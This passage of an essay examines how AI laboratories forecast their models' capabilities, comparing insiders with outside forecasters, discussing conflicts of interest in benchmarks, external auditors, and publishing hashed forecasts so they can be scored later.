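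| Secrecy | High, with selected results published | Usually internal | High | Low for the main forecasts |
| Stability of the yardstick | Low, because tests and thresholds change | High for sales, lower for goals | Low when reports use vague words | High |

A laboratory's capability forecast depends on training runs that its own managers approve, just as the Bank of England's inflation forecast depends on interest rates that its own committee sets. Both can deal with this by stating the plan that the forecast assumes. For example, a laboratory could forecast its next model's score assuming that training uses ten times the compute, and leave the forecast unscored if managers cancel the run. Unlike the Bank, which doesn't calculate the inflation figures, a laboratory often writes the test, runs it and reports the result.

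Incentives can also push a laboratory's forecasts in two directions. Wright reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors would welcome a forecast that models will soon write software unaided, but a forecast that the same models will soon break into networks could oblige the company to build expensive safeguards or delay a launch. Since both abilities depend on understanding code, an outsider could compare what a company tells investors with what it tells regulators, and ask the company to explain any large difference.

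Going public could make forecasting harder inside the laboratories too. A listed AI company whose share price depends on its next model would probably be as wary of an internal prediction market on that model's abilities as Google was of one on its advertising revenue.

Outside judges may become more common. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed in December 2026 to hire an external auditor by the end of the month to monitor model safety. Scoring forecasts is not part of the auditors' job, but an auditor who confirms which capabilities a model had on a given date would also give forecasters the outcomes they need to score their forecasts.

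### Whether insiders forecast better

People inside a laboratory know things that outsiders don't. They have seen unreleased models and know how much compute the next one will use. Sarma and colleagues note that laboratories hold the most informative data on how far AI is automating AI research, such as internal productivity measures and records of code changes.

An example shows how much inside knowledge could improve a short-term forecast. Suppose each of four laboratories independently has a 10% chance of already having a model that will pass the cyber test in March, and no other model can pass in time. An outsider should forecast a 34% chance of a pass. Someone who works at one of the laboratories knows whether its model will pass. If it will, she forecasts 100%. If it won't, she forecasts 27%, the chance that at least one of the other three will pass. Her expected Brier penalty is 0.178,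 compared with 0.226 for the outsider. That is a larger improvement than the Good Judgment Project's training produced in its first year.

An insider's advantage shrinks as the forecast date moves further away. Nobody has yet built the model that might pass a given test in 2029, so the insider can only extrapolate, as outsiders do. She may know which research methods look promising, but she may also be too confident in the ones her colleagues chose.

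Older AI forecasts give little reason to trust experts' long-range predictions. Sarma and colleagues cite Armstrong and Sotala (2015), who analysed 95 timeline predictions and could not distinguish those of experts from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had failed. Many of the predictions were informal and none came from people with access to today's models, so the result doesn't settle how well current laboratory staff would forecast.

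Critics also argue that insiders share assumptions. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters and laboratory staff belong to the same social networks and respond to similar incentives, so their errors may be correlated. In the same report, however, they observe that people who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines, so insiders may agree about the next model but still disagree about the next decade.

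Evidence from other organisations is mixed. Google's employees were too optimistic about their own projects, and outside volunteers beat the American intelligence community's prediction market, though the comparison was not like-for-like. But Ford's experts knew things that the traders in its prediction market had missed. Comparisons of laboratory staff and outsiders on the same resolved questions about AI are hard to find.

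A financial stake can affect the measurement as well as the forecast. Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. Meta submitted to a public leaderboard a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed substantially from the one it released. Both cases show why a forecaster who helps to choose or run a test is a poor judge of whether her prediction about it came true, though neither proves that a forecast was biased.

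Sarma and colleagues conclude that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. However, completely independent forecasters would lose access to the private results that make insiders useful. A laboratory could restore some of that access by giving outside forecasters a confidential summary of its test results and training plans. It could then compare their forecasts with its staff's to see whether access or independence matters more.

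Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators who would have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside testers usually get. Its roadmap set a deadline of 15 December 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support such evaluators, including who should pay them. If the evaluators also made forecasts, they could use much of what insiders know without having a financial stake in the result.

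A laboratory can keep its forecasts about a model secret and still let outsiders check them later. It can write the forecasts in a file, add a long random number and publish a cryptographic hash, which is a short code calculated from the whole file. The hash doesn't reveal the forecasts, but any later change to the file would produce a different hash. Once the model is public, the laboratory can release the original file and let outsiders score the forecasts. An auditor would need to keep a list of every forecast the laboratory had hashed, to prevent the laboratory from releasing only its successes.
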